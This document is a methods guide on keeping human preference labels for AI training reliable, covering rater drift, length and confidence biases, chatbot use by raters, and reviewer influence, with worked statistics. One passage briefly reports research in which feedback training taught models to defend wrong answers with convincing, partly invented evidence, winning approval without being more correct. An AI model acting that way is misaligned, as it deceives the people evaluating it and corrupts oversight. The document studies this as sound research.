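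The mix of items used for feedback can shift raters' standards. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 290 people on a medical labelling platform looked for cancerous blood cells. These cells made up 20% of the images awaiting labels. A third of all the images people saw were test items that showed the correct answer after they responded. When 20% of the test items were cancerous, individuals missed about 35–40% of the cancerous cells and raised false alarms on 10–15% of the others. When half were cancerous, they missed fewer and raised more false alarms, even though the mix of images awaiting labels was the same.

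Companies often draw feedback items at random from production, but raters may then see so few bad outputs that they stop looking for them. A balanced set of good and bad outputs would probably help where missing a harmful output is worse than flagging a harmless one. The company should weigh these two errors when choosing the mix and then keep it the same from month to month, since changing it could cause the drift that the feedback was meant to correct.

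### Retraining on anchor items

If feedback fails, the company can show raters borderline examples with agreed judgments and explain the reasons. It should use retired anchors for this and keep the active ones hidden. Reminding people to be consistent is unlikely to be enough, because it did not work in Levari and colleagues' experiments even when participants were offered a bonus.

The mix of examples matters here too, because its effect can outlast the session. In the blood-cell experiment, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe measured each person's criterion, where zero is neutral and a positive number means reluctance to call a cell cancerous. Some novices had just finished a session with feedback in which cancerous cells became rare. In the next part, half the cells were cancerous and there was no feedback. These novices began it with an average criterion of 0.89, compared with 0.04 for novices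 who had not yet had feedback. The first group was still just as reluctant after 120 images. The groups had only 12 and 13 people, but the gap is large. A retraining session made up mostly of acceptable outputs could leave raters too lenient for some time.

A reasonable session would have equal numbers of passes and failures, most of them close to the boundary. It might also include a few extremely bad outputs, because widening the range reduced the effect in Levari's follow-up, though this is untested on language model outputs. The company should test the retrained raters on unseen anchors a day later and again after a month, and compare them with a randomly chosen group that has not yet had the session.

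### Statistical adjustment

An analyst can correct for a shift in severity without the rater changing how she rates. If the model estimates Marta's severity as 0.4 higher in August than in March, the analyst can add 0.4 to the log-odds of each output passing, then average the results to get the adjusted pass rate. Suppose she passes half the outputs 90% of the time and the other half 40% of the time, for an overall rate of 65%. Adding 0.4 to each gives 93% and 50%, or about 71% overall. Averaging first and adding 0.4 to the log-odds of the overall rate would incorrectly give 73%.

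Epping and colleagues tested a related correction on people who had given each cell a probability of being cancerous instead of a yes or no:

log-odds of corrected probability = α × log-odds of original probability + β

Here β moves every judgment up or down, and α makes them more or less extreme. The researchers estimated both from images with known answers. In the condition where 20% of test images showed cancerous cells, correcting each person's judgments separately raised the share of missed cancers to about 58%. A likely reason is that when cancer is this uncommon, a well-calibrated probability for a difficult case is often below 50%, so it counts as a "no".

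Correcting the group average worked much better. When groups of nine gave an image an average probability of cancer between 29% and 43%, the image was cancerous about 75% of the time. A second correction, applied to the averages, raised many of these above 50%. The groups then missed about 9% of the cancerous cells and wrongly flagged about 3% of the rest. Groups that gave yes-or-no answers had missed 28%, and an image classifier trained on their labels missed 24%. Companies should therefore consider collecting probabilities and adjusting the pooled judgments, at least for safety labels with reliable reference answers. Matters of taste may have no true answer to calibrate against.

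### Relabelling

Relabelling is the most expensive remedy, and none of these studies tested it, so the case for it rests on calculation. Suppose raters produced 100,000 pass/fail labels after their severity rose by 0.4. For 20,000 borderline outputs, the pass rate fell by about ten points, or roughly 2,000 wrong failures. For the other 80,000, which were nearly certain to pass, it fell by about two points, adding about 1,600 more. Relabelling a borderline output is therefore about five times as likely to find a changed label as relabelling one of the others.

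The company has to relabel all the borderline outputs, not just the ones that failed. Suppose these outputs should pass 50% of the time but now pass only 40%. If raters with the old standard relabel only the 60% that failed, they will pass half of them, raising the overall pass rate to 70%. The rate would then be 20 points too high instead of 10 points too low.

Pairwise labels rarely need correction unless the new standard applies to a feature that only one of the two outputs has. If the company needs only a corrected monthly pass rate, it can adjust the rate without relabelling. Relabelling makes sense when the individual labels will be used to train a model and the change in standard is large enough to alter many of them.

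### When to adopt the new standard

Some changes in standards are appropriate. Levari and colleagues point out that a shopper should accept speckled bananas as ripe when yellow ones become scarce, but a police officer should not start treating jaywalking as assault when violent crime falls. Similarly, a rating criterion such as "among the best answers available" should become harder to satisfy as models improve, but "could make someone ill" should keep the same meaning from month to month.

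A stricter standard may also come from learning. Marta may now mark down answers about rice that give no storage time because she has learned that users need one, or because she has read so many complete answers that any omission looks bad. Her scores would be the same in both cases, and agreement among the raters doesn't show which explanation is right, since they have all been reading the same improved outputs.

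The company should collect outputs on which the March and August standards give different results and show them to experts who haven't worked on the project. The experts should judge them against the purpose of the criterion, without knowing which standard produced which result. If they mostly favor the August results, the company should adopt the new standard, write it into the instructions with a date, and update the anchors. If they mostly favor the March results, it should correct the raters. If they split evenly, the criterion is probably too vague, and rewriting it will help more than retraining raters.

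Scores given under a new, better standard can't be compared directly with earlier ones. To measure the effect of the change, the company can have two groups of raters judge the same mix of old and new outputs, one using the old instructions and the other using the new ones, so that nobody has to switch. This shows how much of a fall in the pass rate comes from the new rule. For training, the company should relabel older borderline outputs or leave them out, because otherwise the same answer will count as a pass in one part of the dataset and a failure in another.

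## Checking whether raters have learned shortcuts

Raters tend to favour longer and more confident answers, sometimes even when the length or confidence adds nothing. None of the studies cited here tracks whether either preference changes the longer raters stay on a project. There are good reasons to expect these preferences to grow and others to expect them to shrink, so a company has to test its own raters.

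### Raters miss mistakes in confident answers

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. Hidden instructions made some outputs cautious or authoritative in tone, and others simple or complex in wording. One group of crowd workers scored the 1,500 outputs for overall quality, and another marked the errors in each. The researchers then checked a sample of 300 themselves to estimate the true error rates.

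| Tone of the output | Raters reported a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Confident | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The raters reported less than a third as many errors in the confident outputs as in the cautious ones, although the researchers found about twice as many. The cautious outputs were shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong, which may explain why the researchers found fewer errors in them, but not why the raters reported more. The raters also noticed repetition in only 1.2% of the confident outputs, while the researchers found it in 10.5%.

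Complex wording did not hide factual errors in the same way. Raters reported them in fewer of the complex outputs than the simply worded ones (4.4%, compared with 5.1%), but the researchers also found them in fewer of the complex outputs (18.6%, compared with 25.0%).

Outputs that a third group of raters found more assertive also received higher overall quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68. This is weaker evidence of a shortcut, because good answers may also sound more assertive. The researchers also acknowledge that their checks were not strictly unbiased. The models are now several generations old, so the error rates are of historical interest, but people probably still look less hard for mistakes in an answer that sounds confident. Lamparth and colleagues cite later work in which raters marked down expressions of uncertainty, and some reward models scored a hedged correct answer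 below a confident wrong one.

### Longer answers usually win

Lamparth and colleagues also collect the evidence on answer length. Always picking the longer answer correctly predicts 57.1% of people's choices in Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, and 57.7% in the PRISM dataset. In Hosking and colleagues' study, quality scores rose with length until repetition became a problem.

For *PARIKSHA*, Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) collected about 65,000 pairwise judgments of answers in ten Indian languages. Raters slightly favoured the longer answer. This preference grew with the difference in length but weakened once the difference passed 100 words, possibly because very long answers in these languages contained gibberish. Most of the raters who gave feedback had never worked with language model outputs, so at least some of the preference is likely to be present on a rater's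 first day.

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) found no length preference when Mechanical Turk workers compared 500 pairs of answers, with four workers judging each pair. The preferred and rejected answers both averaged 49.5 words. But the researchers had capped answers at 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, so the differences in length were probably small. Watts and colleagues found the weakest preference when differences were small. Equal averages could also hide a preference for length if the shorter answers happened to be better. Bansal and colleagues warn that their result does not mean people have no general preference for longer answers.

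The task format may also matter. In some of Bansal and colleagues' examples, raters gave the denser answer a higher score when they judged answers one at a time, but chose the more accurate one when they compared the two. A company should therefore test for shortcuts in the format it uses for its training labels.

### When length is a fair sign of quality

A rater who prefers a longer answer is not necessarily using a shortcut. She may prefer an answer about freezing rice because it also says how long the rice keeps, which makes it both longer and better. A reward model that ignored length altogether would learn less from her choice. Lamparth and colleagues describe two methods of removing the influence of length from reward models. Both made the models worse at predicting raters' choices and more than doubled their failures on prompts where raters wanted the longer answer.

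Extra length helps only up to a point, though. In one cited study, reward model scores stopped rising with length after roughly 100 tokens. Language models also sometimes add qualifications and elaboration when they are uncertain, and these longer answers tend to be worse.

A practical check is to delete the extra text and ask whether the user has lost anything. If the longer rice answer only restates the question and adds a summary at the end, the user hasn't. Confidence should be checked similarly, by asking whether the evidence justifies a firm tone. The evidence is strong enough for "cool the rice quickly", but not for a guess about why someone's freezer has stopped working.

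### Why the preference might grow or shrink

Time pressure gives raters a reason to take shortcuts. In CWA's survey of US data workers, more than half of those who were given an estimated time per task said it was often too short to do the work accurately. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) reproduces the account of a rater on Google's AI products who felt pressure to finish dozens of tasks a day, each within ten minutes.

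But constant pressure affects new and experienced raters alike, so it produces a change with tenure only if raters gradually learn which parts of the work they can safely skip. A cut in the time allowed affects everyone on the same date, but raters who worked through it would appear in the logs to have changed with experience. A trainer writing in The Spinoff, a New Zealand magazine, describes a company that reduced the time it paid for at the full rate partway through a project.

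Paying by the item has a similar effect. At 50 cents a pair, a rater who spends three minutes on each earns $10 an hour, and one who spends one minute earns $30. Hosking and colleagues paid £0.60 for each pair checked for errors, and the median worker earned over £13 an hour. The typical worker therefore spent less than three minutes reading two answers, checking each for seven kinds of error and looking up any doubtful facts. That may partly explain why workers missed so many mistakes.

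Raters can learn a shortcut directly from checks that reward the majority answer. Suppose two outputs are equally good and a company compares each label with the majority of three other raters. If each of those raters picks the longer output 55% of the time, the majority picks it 57% of the time, and if each picks it 62% of the time, the majority picks it 68% of the time. In the second case, a rater who always chooses the longer output passes 68% of these checks, while one with no preference passes half. The reward for using the shortcut grows as more raters adopt it, and pressure from reviewers can work the same way.

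Experience could also weaken the preference. Raters who have read several thousand answers may stop being impressed by the friendly openings and closing summaries they have seen many times. Feedback on factual errors should also help, because it shows raters when a fluent answer they liked was wrong. Hosking and colleagues suggest that a selected group of trained and motivated raters would show less bias than casual crowd workers, though they did not test this.

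Raters who first went through a list of possible errors did give overall scores that were more closely related to those errors. A company could easily add this step to its interface, but it probably only leads raters to give more weight to the errors they notice, since the raters who missed most of the errors in confident answers were using the same kind of list.

The closest evidence on tenure comes from Hata and colleagues' study of workers who wrote image descriptions. About 7% of them came to rely on stock phrases that suited almost any picture, but a shortcut in writing is weak evidence about how people choose between two answers. Hosking and colleagues let workers return up to 200 times but did not separate the results by number of visits. Even 200 pairs would have taken a typical worker only about nine hours.

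### Building pairs that differ only in length or tone

The test needs pairs in which the longer or more confident output is no better than the other. The simplest way to make one is to edit a real output. For example, an editor takes the three-sentence rice answer and adds a closing summary and an opening that restates the question, but no new advice. Experts who do not supervise the raters then confirm that the two versions contain the same information.

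Padding is a small fault, so a careful rater should choose the padded version slightly less than half the time. The test therefore compares experienced raters with new ones, not with a target of 50%. Edited pairs can look artificial, so the company should also include pairs of separately written outputs on which experts split evenly.

A second set of pairs, in which the extra text is useful, shows whether experienced raters have learned something worthwhile. These invented figures give the share of raters who choose the longer output.

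| | Padding, new raters | Padding, experienced raters | Useful detail, new raters | Useful detail, experienced raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 55% | 62% | 75% | 80% |
| Learning | 55% | 48% | 75% | 82% |

Experienced raters choose the useful longer answer more often in both rows, so only the padded pairs show whether a rater has come to like length or has become better at recognising useful detail.

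For tone, the editor might change "cool the rice quickly" to "it's probably best to cool the rice fairly quickly". Asking a language model for a cautious version is riskier because it can change more than the tone. Hosking and colleagues' cautious instruction raised refusals from 3.5% to 24% and made the outputs shorter. The hedged version should be slightly longer in half of the tone pairs and slightly shorter in the other half, or raters' preferences about length will be mistaken for a preference for confidence.

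A separate check can test whether the 2023 finding varies with rater tenure. The company puts the same factual mistake in a confident and a cautious version of an answer, randomly shows each rater one version, and counts how many new and experienced raters notice the mistake. If experienced raters miss it more often than new raters in the confident version but not in the cautious one, they have probably come to rely on tone.

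The company hides these pairs the same way it hides anchor items, gives them to both groups in the same weeks, and never shows a rater two versions of the same pair.

### How many judgments the test needs

Suppose new raters choose the longer output in 55% of padded pairs and experienced raters choose it in 62%. In log-odds, that is

log(0.55/0.45) = 0.20 for new raters, and log(0.62/0.38) = 0.49 for experienced raters

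The difference of 0.29 is almost as large as the 0.3 preference for length that reversed some close choices in the earlier example.

To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold, each group needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.55 × 0.45 + 0.62 × 0.38) / (0.62 − 0.55)² = 773 judgments

This assumes independent judgments, so the company has to multiply the total by the correction used earlier for correlated raters, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of pairs each rater judges and ρ is the correlation between judgments by the same rater. The table uses a ρ of 0.05, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points in how often each rater chooses the longer output.

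| Pairs per rater | Judgments needed per group | Raters needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 773 | 773 |
| 20 | 1,507 | 76 |
| 50 | 2,667 | 54 |
| 200 | 8,464 | 43 |

Beyond about 50 pairs per rater, adding pairs barely reduces the number of raters needed. With a ρ of 0.05, each group needs at least 39 raters, regardless of the number of pairs. A company with only 15 experienced raters can't run this comparison reliably, but it could follow the same people from their first month. This removes each person's starting preference from the comparison and makes the estimate more precise.

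Suppose 76 raters in each group judge 20 pairs each, and the results are 55% and 62%. The estimated difference is seven points, with a 95% confidence interval from about two to 12. An analyst who ignored the clustering would report a margin of 3.5 points instead of 4.9. If all the raters judge the same 20 pairs, a few oddly written ones could decide the result, so it is better to draw each rater's 20 from a pool of several hundred.

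### Estimating how the preference changes with tenure

Dividing raters into new and experienced wastes information when their service ranges from one week to a year. A regression can use every rater's actual tenure:

log-odds of choosing the left output = a + c × Q + [b + g × T + u(r) + v(r) × T] × L

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| a | Any general preference for the left-hand side |
| Q | How much better experts judge the left output to be; zero for matched pairs |
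| c | How strongly raters respond to that difference in quality |
| L | How much longer the left output is, in hundreds of words; negative if it is shorter |
| T | The rater's months on the project |
| b | The average new rater's preference for length |
| g | The average change in that preference per month |
| u(r), v(r) | How far rater r's starting preference and monthly change differ from the average |

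If the outputs in each pair differ by 100 words and the experienced raters have served six months, then b in the worked example is 0.20 and g is 0.29/6, or about 0.05 a month. The term v(r) accounts for differences between raters, since some may acquire the habit quickly and others not at all. Leaving it out would treat all raters as changing at the same rate and make the margin of error on g too narrow.

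The formula assumes that a 200-word difference has twice the effect of a 100-word one. Watts and colleagues' results suggest otherwise, so the company should use one standard difference or estimate small and large differences separately. To test tone, the analyst adds a second bracket of the same form, with L replaced by a variable that shows which output is more confident.

A positive g may only reflect differences between cohorts, unless the company assigned start dates at random. The company also can't tell from the results which individual raters have learned the shortcut. With 20 pairs, the margin of error on one rater's preference is about 0.9 in log-odds, three times the change the company is looking for.

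### Why ordinary live items mislead

Checking how often raters choose the longer output in their normal work is not a good substitute for the matched pairs, because the model changes while the raters gain experience. Lamparth and colleagues cite several studies in which models trained on preferences wrote longer and longer outputs, in one case longer than anything in the training data. This can change how often the longer of two live outputs is better.

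In the following invented example, raters with no taste for length pick the better output 75% of the time.

| | January | July, longer outputs have improved | July, longer outputs have more padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer output is really better | 50% | 60% | 40% |
| Change in raters' taste for length | – | None | +0.29 |
| Raters choose the longer output | 50% | 55% | 50% |

In the first July column, raters have only kept recognising better answers, but they seem to have developed a length preference. In the second, they have developed a length preference of the full 0.29 used in the worked example, but the live figures are the same as in January.

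The reward model's score is not a reliable control for quality in the regression, because the company trained the model on the same raters' labels. If those raters favour length, the score already counts length as quality, and controlling for it removes part of the effect the test is meant to find. Outside experts can judge a random sample of live pairs instead, but this is slow because they need to check the facts and ignore the style.

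Confidence is even harder to study in live items. Lamparth and colleagues describe an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback taught models to defend wrong answers with more convincing evidence, some of it invented. People's approval rose while correctness barely changed. If raters accept confident wrong answers more often in July than in January, the model may have become more persuasive without any change in the raters. Fixed pairs rule this out because the text is the same in both months.

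### Raters who ask a chatbot

A rater can also paste both outputs into a chatbot and record its choice, in which case the company is paying for human judgment but training on another model's preferences. Many raters who do this will share the chatbot's mistakes, and averaging their labels won't remove those mistakes.

Workers and managers both describe using AI to complete training tasks as a problem. In September 2026, Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that multiple OpenAI contractors had lost their jobs for it. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, which covers the same investigation, adds that some projects involve more than 10,000 contractors and that one worker said colleagues use AI "all the time". Mercor, which supplied two of the three contractors interviewed, said it removes anyone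 it confirms has used AI to complete a task.

None of these reports gives a rate of language model use for preference labels, and the available figures are for written answers. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected free text from crowd workers. Forty-four of the 100 had seen workers use language models. The paper also cites earlier estimates that 30–40% of workers do so. The rate for preference labels could be lower, because clicking on an answer takes less effort than writing one, or higher, because a click leaves no text that could reveal the use of a model.

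Raters' use of chatbots may grow with tenure. HuffPost Greece's *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* summarises a *New Scientist* article in which a trainer, called Carol, says she first used a chatbot to check her work against the guidelines because she was terrified of losing her income. After that, it became easier to put everything through one. This is a single account, and many new raters presumably use chatbots from their first day, so replacing experienced raters would not obviously help.

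Even asking a chatbot for a second opinion changes a rater's labels. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment in which 410 people labelled subjective material, some of them with suggestions from a language model. Those who saw the suggestions chose labels closer to the model's and were more confident, but they worked no faster. A rater who consults a chatbot before deciding for herself may sincerely believe that it didn't influence her.

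Chatbot use is hard to detect because most preference labels contain no text. When raters must explain their choice in writing, reviewers can look for a generic style. The OpenAI guidelines quoted by IBTimes Australia tell reviewers not to use automatic detectors, which the guidelines call unreliable, and to look instead for an overall pattern, including repetitive phrasing and unusually fast work. Another trainer in the *New Scientist* interviews says that only careless people get caught, since anyone can ask a chatbot to avoid its usual style. One company took random screenshots and found chatbots open in other tabs, but raters can avoid this by using a chatbot on their phone.

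A rater can agree with a chatbot without copying it. In Bansal and colleagues' study, GPT-3.5 matched the majority of three raters 60.5% of the time, and a fourth human rater matched that majority 62.7% of the time. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) propose a better comparison in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*. They measure how far raters agree with one another after accounting for the chatbot's answers. Suppose a chatbot chooses output A in 100 pairs, but B is better in 20 of them. Two careful raters will often choose B on the same pairs. A rater who copies the chatbot will always choose A, and one who adds a few random Bs to hide the copying will usually put them on the wrong pairs. The method detected low-effort cheating in real crowdsourcing data, but would probably work less well when the company doesn't know which chatbot a rater uses.

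A company can also include anchor items on which several popular chatbots choose the wrong output. A rater who repeatedly makes the chatbots' mistakes but does well on other anchors of similar difficulty is worth checking. The company has to test these items against new chatbots every few months. A sudden fall in the number of ties may be another sign of chatbot use. In Watts and colleagues' study, when human raters thought both answers contained invented facts, GPT-4 picked a winner 87% of the time, compared with 53% for the humans. Newer chatbots may behave differently.

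None of these signs alone justifies dismissing someone. Data Workers' Inquiry, which publishes workers' accounts of their jobs, describes people on the Outlier platform who risked being accused of using AI because they wrote too well. A fairer next step is to ask the rater to explain several recent choices aloud. Watts and colleagues' raters recorded a spoken reason for every comparison. Spoken reasons are harder to fake than typed ones, and they give the company something to check before it accuses anyone.

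## Arranging review so that raters do not just copy the reviewer

When a reviewer checks a rater's work, the rater can learn the company's policy, the reviewer's personal taste, or both. Agreement between them rises in every case, so it can't show which the rater has learned. The best safeguard is to have several reviewers judge the same pairs as each rater without seeing the rater's answers, and to let raters contest corrections without risking their pay. The most detailed evidence comes from exam marking, where accuracy varied more between training teams than between markers in the same team. How quickly preference raters converge on a reviewer's judgments is still unknown.

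### How pay and dismissal reward guessing

Marta's reviewer dislikes answers that open with a safety warning, although the written instructions allow them. Suppose she and the reviewer disagree for this reason on a tenth of her pairs, and she matches the reviewer on 95% of the rest. She then passes about 86% of checks (0.9 × 95%) if she uses her own judgment, and about 95% if she copies the reviewer's taste. If the pass mark is 90%, she has to copy the reviewer to keep her job.

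Dismissals also raise average agreement with the reviewer. If the company removes everyone below 90%, the raters who remain either shared the reviewer's taste from the start or adopted it. A manager who sees average agreement climb from 86% towards 95% would probably report that quality had improved.

Fieldwork at labelling companies suggests that workers do learn to think this way. For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), Miceli, Schuessler and Yang spent several weeks at two image-labelling companies, in Argentina and Bulgaria, and drew on 24 interviews. Staff defined quality, in one form or another, as doing what the client expects. One team had the unusual freedom to invent its own categories for vehicles at a gas station, but its quality analyst said they still tried to "guess what the client would value the most". Workers mostly took doubts up the hierarchy, from reviewer to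 team leader to quality analyst to client, instead of discussing them with one another, so the opinion of one person at the top could settle a question for everyone below.

A reviewer at the Argentine company recalled that she was certain of her interpretation until the client rejected it, and then concluded she had been wrong all along. A rater may therefore sincerely come to believe the reviewer's interpretation, and asking raters whether they are copying someone will not reveal this.

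The pressure is greater on open platforms. *The Data-Production Dispositif* (Miceli and Posada, 2022) draws on 210 instruction documents and 55 interviews, mostly with workers on three platforms in Venezuela and at a company in Argentina. Some instructions threatened to ban workers and withhold their pay for "low quality responses". One worker said that a platform expelled people even when they had followed the instructions thoroughly, and another said that workers could be banned for asking about a ban.

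The platforms checked each worker's answers against that worker's earlier answers, labels set in advance and the majority answer. Workers responded by sharing guides on how to stay with the majority. One platform check treated a changed answer on a repeated item as spam, which gave workers who had learned from a mistake a reason to repeat it. For this reason, answers to hidden repeats should not affect a rater's pay.

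*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers, calls this behaviour "performative alignment", meaning that workers give the answer they think the requester wants in order to avoid losing money. The interviews show that the incentive exists and that workers respond to it, but not how many labels it changes. The incentive is probably weaker for a well-paid specialist with other job offers than for someone who depends on one platform for medicine and food.

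### Examination markers and their teams

*Rater Accuracy and Training Group Effects in Expert and Supervisor-Based Monitoring Systems* (Baird, Meadows and colleagues, 2017) measured how closely 567 markers matched reference marks on 22 A-level papers, the exams that students in England usually take at 18. The markers worked in 110 teams of about five. Each team trained for a day around a table with its supervisor, discussing sample answers the principal examiner had already marked.

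Each marker then submitted about ten students' scripts for checking. Five were photocopies that every marker on the paper received, with reference marks from the principal examiner. The other five came from the marker's own pile, and the supervisor re-marked them with the marker's score in view. Across 5,500 checks, the researchers measured the gap between each marker's score and the reference as a percentage of the maximum score. They allowed for the checking method and the type of marking scheme, then split the remaining variation.

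| Source of remaining variation | Principal examiner's marks | Supervisor's marks |
|---|---|---|
| Question paper | 7% | 4% |
| Team | 16% | 8% |
| Marker within the team | 6% | 12% |
| Script | 2% | – |
| Everything else | 69% | 77% |

The difference between teams is large enough to matter. Some papers called for one overall judgment, which makes them more like preference labelling than papers with points for each step. On these papers, the typical gap from the principal examiner in the model was 2.7 percentage points. The estimated gap was about 1.5 points for a team one standard deviation more accurate than average, and 4.6 for a team one standard deviation less accurate. For markers within a team, the same comparison gives 1.9 and 3.7 points.

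When supervisors set the reference marks, the differences between teams halved and the differences within teams doubled. A supervisor who has led a team towards an unusual standard will also use that standard to check its work, so the team's marking looks normal. Baird and colleagues suspect supervisors also exaggerated the differences between their stronger and weaker markers.

Markers also seemed more accurate when their own supervisor checked them. Their scores differed from the supervisor's by an average of 3.2 points, compared with 4.3 from the principal examiner's, and the gap with the supervisor was smaller on 17 of the 22 papers. The researchers think that seeing the first score drew supervisors towards it, and they cite two studies from the 1970s in which hiding the first score reduced agreement between markers. Markers chose which of their scripts to submit, so they could have picked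 flattering ones, but the researchers doubt they had time.

These results are a reason not to let one reviewer decide whom to dismiss. The marker effects estimated from the two checks had a correlation of 0.60. If those effects follow a normal distribution, only about four in ten of the markers in the bottom tenth by their supervisors' marks would also be in the bottom tenth by the principal examiner's.

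The study can't show that markers adopted their supervisor's taste. It measured the size of each gap but not its direction, so of two equally inaccurate teammates, one could have been harsh and the other lenient. It also had no information about markers' backgrounds, and some teams may have had better markers. But the supervisors did not set the principal examiner's marks, so differences in how supervisors re-marked can't explain the team effect measured against those marks. The researchers attribute that effect to discussion at the training tables.

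The data come from the start of marking in 2003, so they show similarity within teams but not whether it grows with tenure. They suggest that a team can develop its own standard within days. A company that wants to measure a reviewer's influence should test raters before their first training session with that reviewer, because a baseline from the end of the first month may be too late.

### What direct contact improves

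Keeping raters away from the people who set the task would prevent some copying, but it would probably also make the work worse. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues, 2025) followed two groups at IBM for about a year. The raters wrote conversations to test chatbots that answer from retrieved documents. They had to ask difficult questions, find relevant passages and correct the chatbot's answers.

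Seven internal raters could message the researchers or meet them by video, and got immediate, personal replies. Forty external raters worked for a vendor, whose representative met the researchers weekly and decided how to pass on their feedback. After a pilot, the researchers asked both groups for harder and more varied questions.

| Average per conversation | Internal, pilot | External, pilot | Internal, main task | External, main task |
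|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns | 3.7 | 4.0 | 7.6 | 4.2 |
| Answers edited | 1.5 | 1.1 | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| Different relevant passages | 4.0 | 4.5 | 17.1 | 7.3 |

The groups began at about the same level, but the internal raters improved much more, even though the external figures leave out the 309 conversations, out of 800, that the vendor rejected. Some of the gap is due to conversation length, since the internal raters used only about 30% more passages per turn.

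The internal raters produced about 1,500 conversations, compared with the other group's 5,000, and spent 60 to 75 minutes on each instead of 30 to 45. Rosenthal and colleagues also report that the internal group's work was less varied, although each conversation drew on more passages. It may have been less varied because seven people had fewer ideas than 40, or because all seven were writing to suit the same requesters.

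The groups differed in pay and experience as well as contact. Internal raters earned an hourly wage, while external raters earned money only for accepted conversations, which rewards speed. Five of the seven internal raters had at least five years' labelling experience, while 16 of the 24 external raters who answered a survey had less than three. The similar pilot results suggest that experience is not the whole explanation, but the pilot may have been too easy to reveal the effect of experience.

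The internal raters also did the final reviewing. They accepted 87% of their own group's conversations and 69% of the external group's. Automatic checks had flagged a possible fault in 74% of the external conversations they rejected, but also in 60% of the external conversations they accepted after editing. They may have accepted more of their own group's conversations because those were better, because the group shared an idea of good work, or out of loyalty. A reviewer from neither group who didn't know who had written each conversation could have helped to separate these explanations.

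Some evidence suggests that direct contact with the researchers taught internal raters how to do the task, as well as what the researchers liked. All seven internal raters described the steps of the task in the intended order, while three of the ten external raters who had written over 100 conversations did not. The internal raters' questions also helped the researchers find faults in the instructions that were causing trouble for external raters. A company should therefore keep direct contact for teaching and answering questions, and have other people judge whether the teaching worked.

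### When convergence is the aim

A company with a written policy wants its raters to converge on it. If the policy allows a model to explain what a medicine does but not to recommend a dose, a rater who prefers an answer that recommends one has made a mistake, even if the preference is sincere. Raters applying their own versions of the policy would only make the labels inconsistent. Miceli and colleagues criticise how clients impose their views, but say standardisation is not harmful in itself. The workers they met found tasks easier with clear instructions and tended to feel overwhelmed without them.

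This argument is right as far as the written policy goes. Two strangers can apply "prefer the shorter of two equally complete answers" and mostly agree, but "prefer the more helpful answer" is too vague for that, so the reviewer's taste decides. One worker told Miceli and Posada that the examples in a hate speech task covered only simple cases, and that the requester would not count "kick the latinos out" as hateful, though a Latino reader might. A company can choose a narrow definition, but it should write it down so that raters don't have to learn it from having their answers marked wrong.

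The argument is weakest when the company wants to know what people prefer. If half of all users like a safety warning at the start of an answer, training every rater to dislike it removes the information the company is paying for.

### Testing with a reviewer the rater has never met

A rater who has learned the policy should agree more with anyone who applies it well, while one who has learned a reviewer's taste should agree more only with that reviewer. To test this, the rater's own reviewer and an outside reviewer independently judge the same new pairs. Suppose they agree on 80% of them. On the other 20%, the rater has to side with one or the other, so

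agreement with own reviewer = 0.8 × a + 0.2 × s

agreement with outside reviewer = 0.8 × a + 0.2 × (1 − s)

Here a is how often the rater matches the reviewers when the reviewers agree, and s is how often the rater sides with their own reviewer when the reviewers disagree.

| What the rater has learned | a | s | Agreement with own reviewer | Agreement with outside reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
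| Nothing yet | 75% | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| The policy | 90% | 50% | 82% | 82% |
| The reviewer's taste | 75% | 80% | 76% | 64% |
| Some of both | 85% | 70% | 82% | 74% |

A company that uses only the rater's own reviewer would see 82% in both the second and fourth rows, so it could not tell them apart.

A high s does not prove copying, because the rater's own reviewer may understand the policy better. The company should therefore assign raters to teams at random and give the disputed pairs to both reviewers' teams. If the first reviewer's team sides with that reviewer 65% of the time and the other team does so 45% of the time, the 20-point difference is probably due to which team the raters are on. If both teams side with the first reviewer 65% of the time, that reviewer's influence on their own team does not explain the agreement.

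With about 85 disputed pairs, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a rise in one rater's s from 50% to 65%. Reviewers would have to judge about 425 pairs to find those 85. The rater needs to see only the disputed pairs, mixed in with ordinary work. The company should use new pairs each time it repeats the test.

Two reviewers who trained under the same manager may share preferences that this comparison would miss. A third judge who has read the written policy but never worked with the team can help reveal them.

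### Blind second judgments

Reviewers also copy raters when they accept an answer without really judging it. Munir and colleagues report that people who check a model's suggested labels are more likely to confirm a plausible suggestion than to do the work of disagreeing with it. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) found only a weak tendency to under-report errors in such suggestions, and bonuses for the best performers made no meaningful difference to accuracy. These findings concern machine suggestions, but the temptation to save effort is similar when reviewers check a colleague's label.

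Even occasional acceptance without checking can distort the figures. If a reviewer would independently agree with a rater on 73% of pairs but approves 30% of labels unread, measured agreement is

0.3 + 0.7 × 73% = 81%

The reviewer should therefore see the pair in a new left-right order, without the rater's name, and record a choice before seeing any earlier answer. If the two choices differ, a third person judges the pair without knowing who chose what. The company should count the rater's label as an error only if the third person also rejects it and can point to a rule or fact. Otherwise it should record the pair as a close call because, as Liu and colleagues point out, a different preference is not necessarily a mistake.

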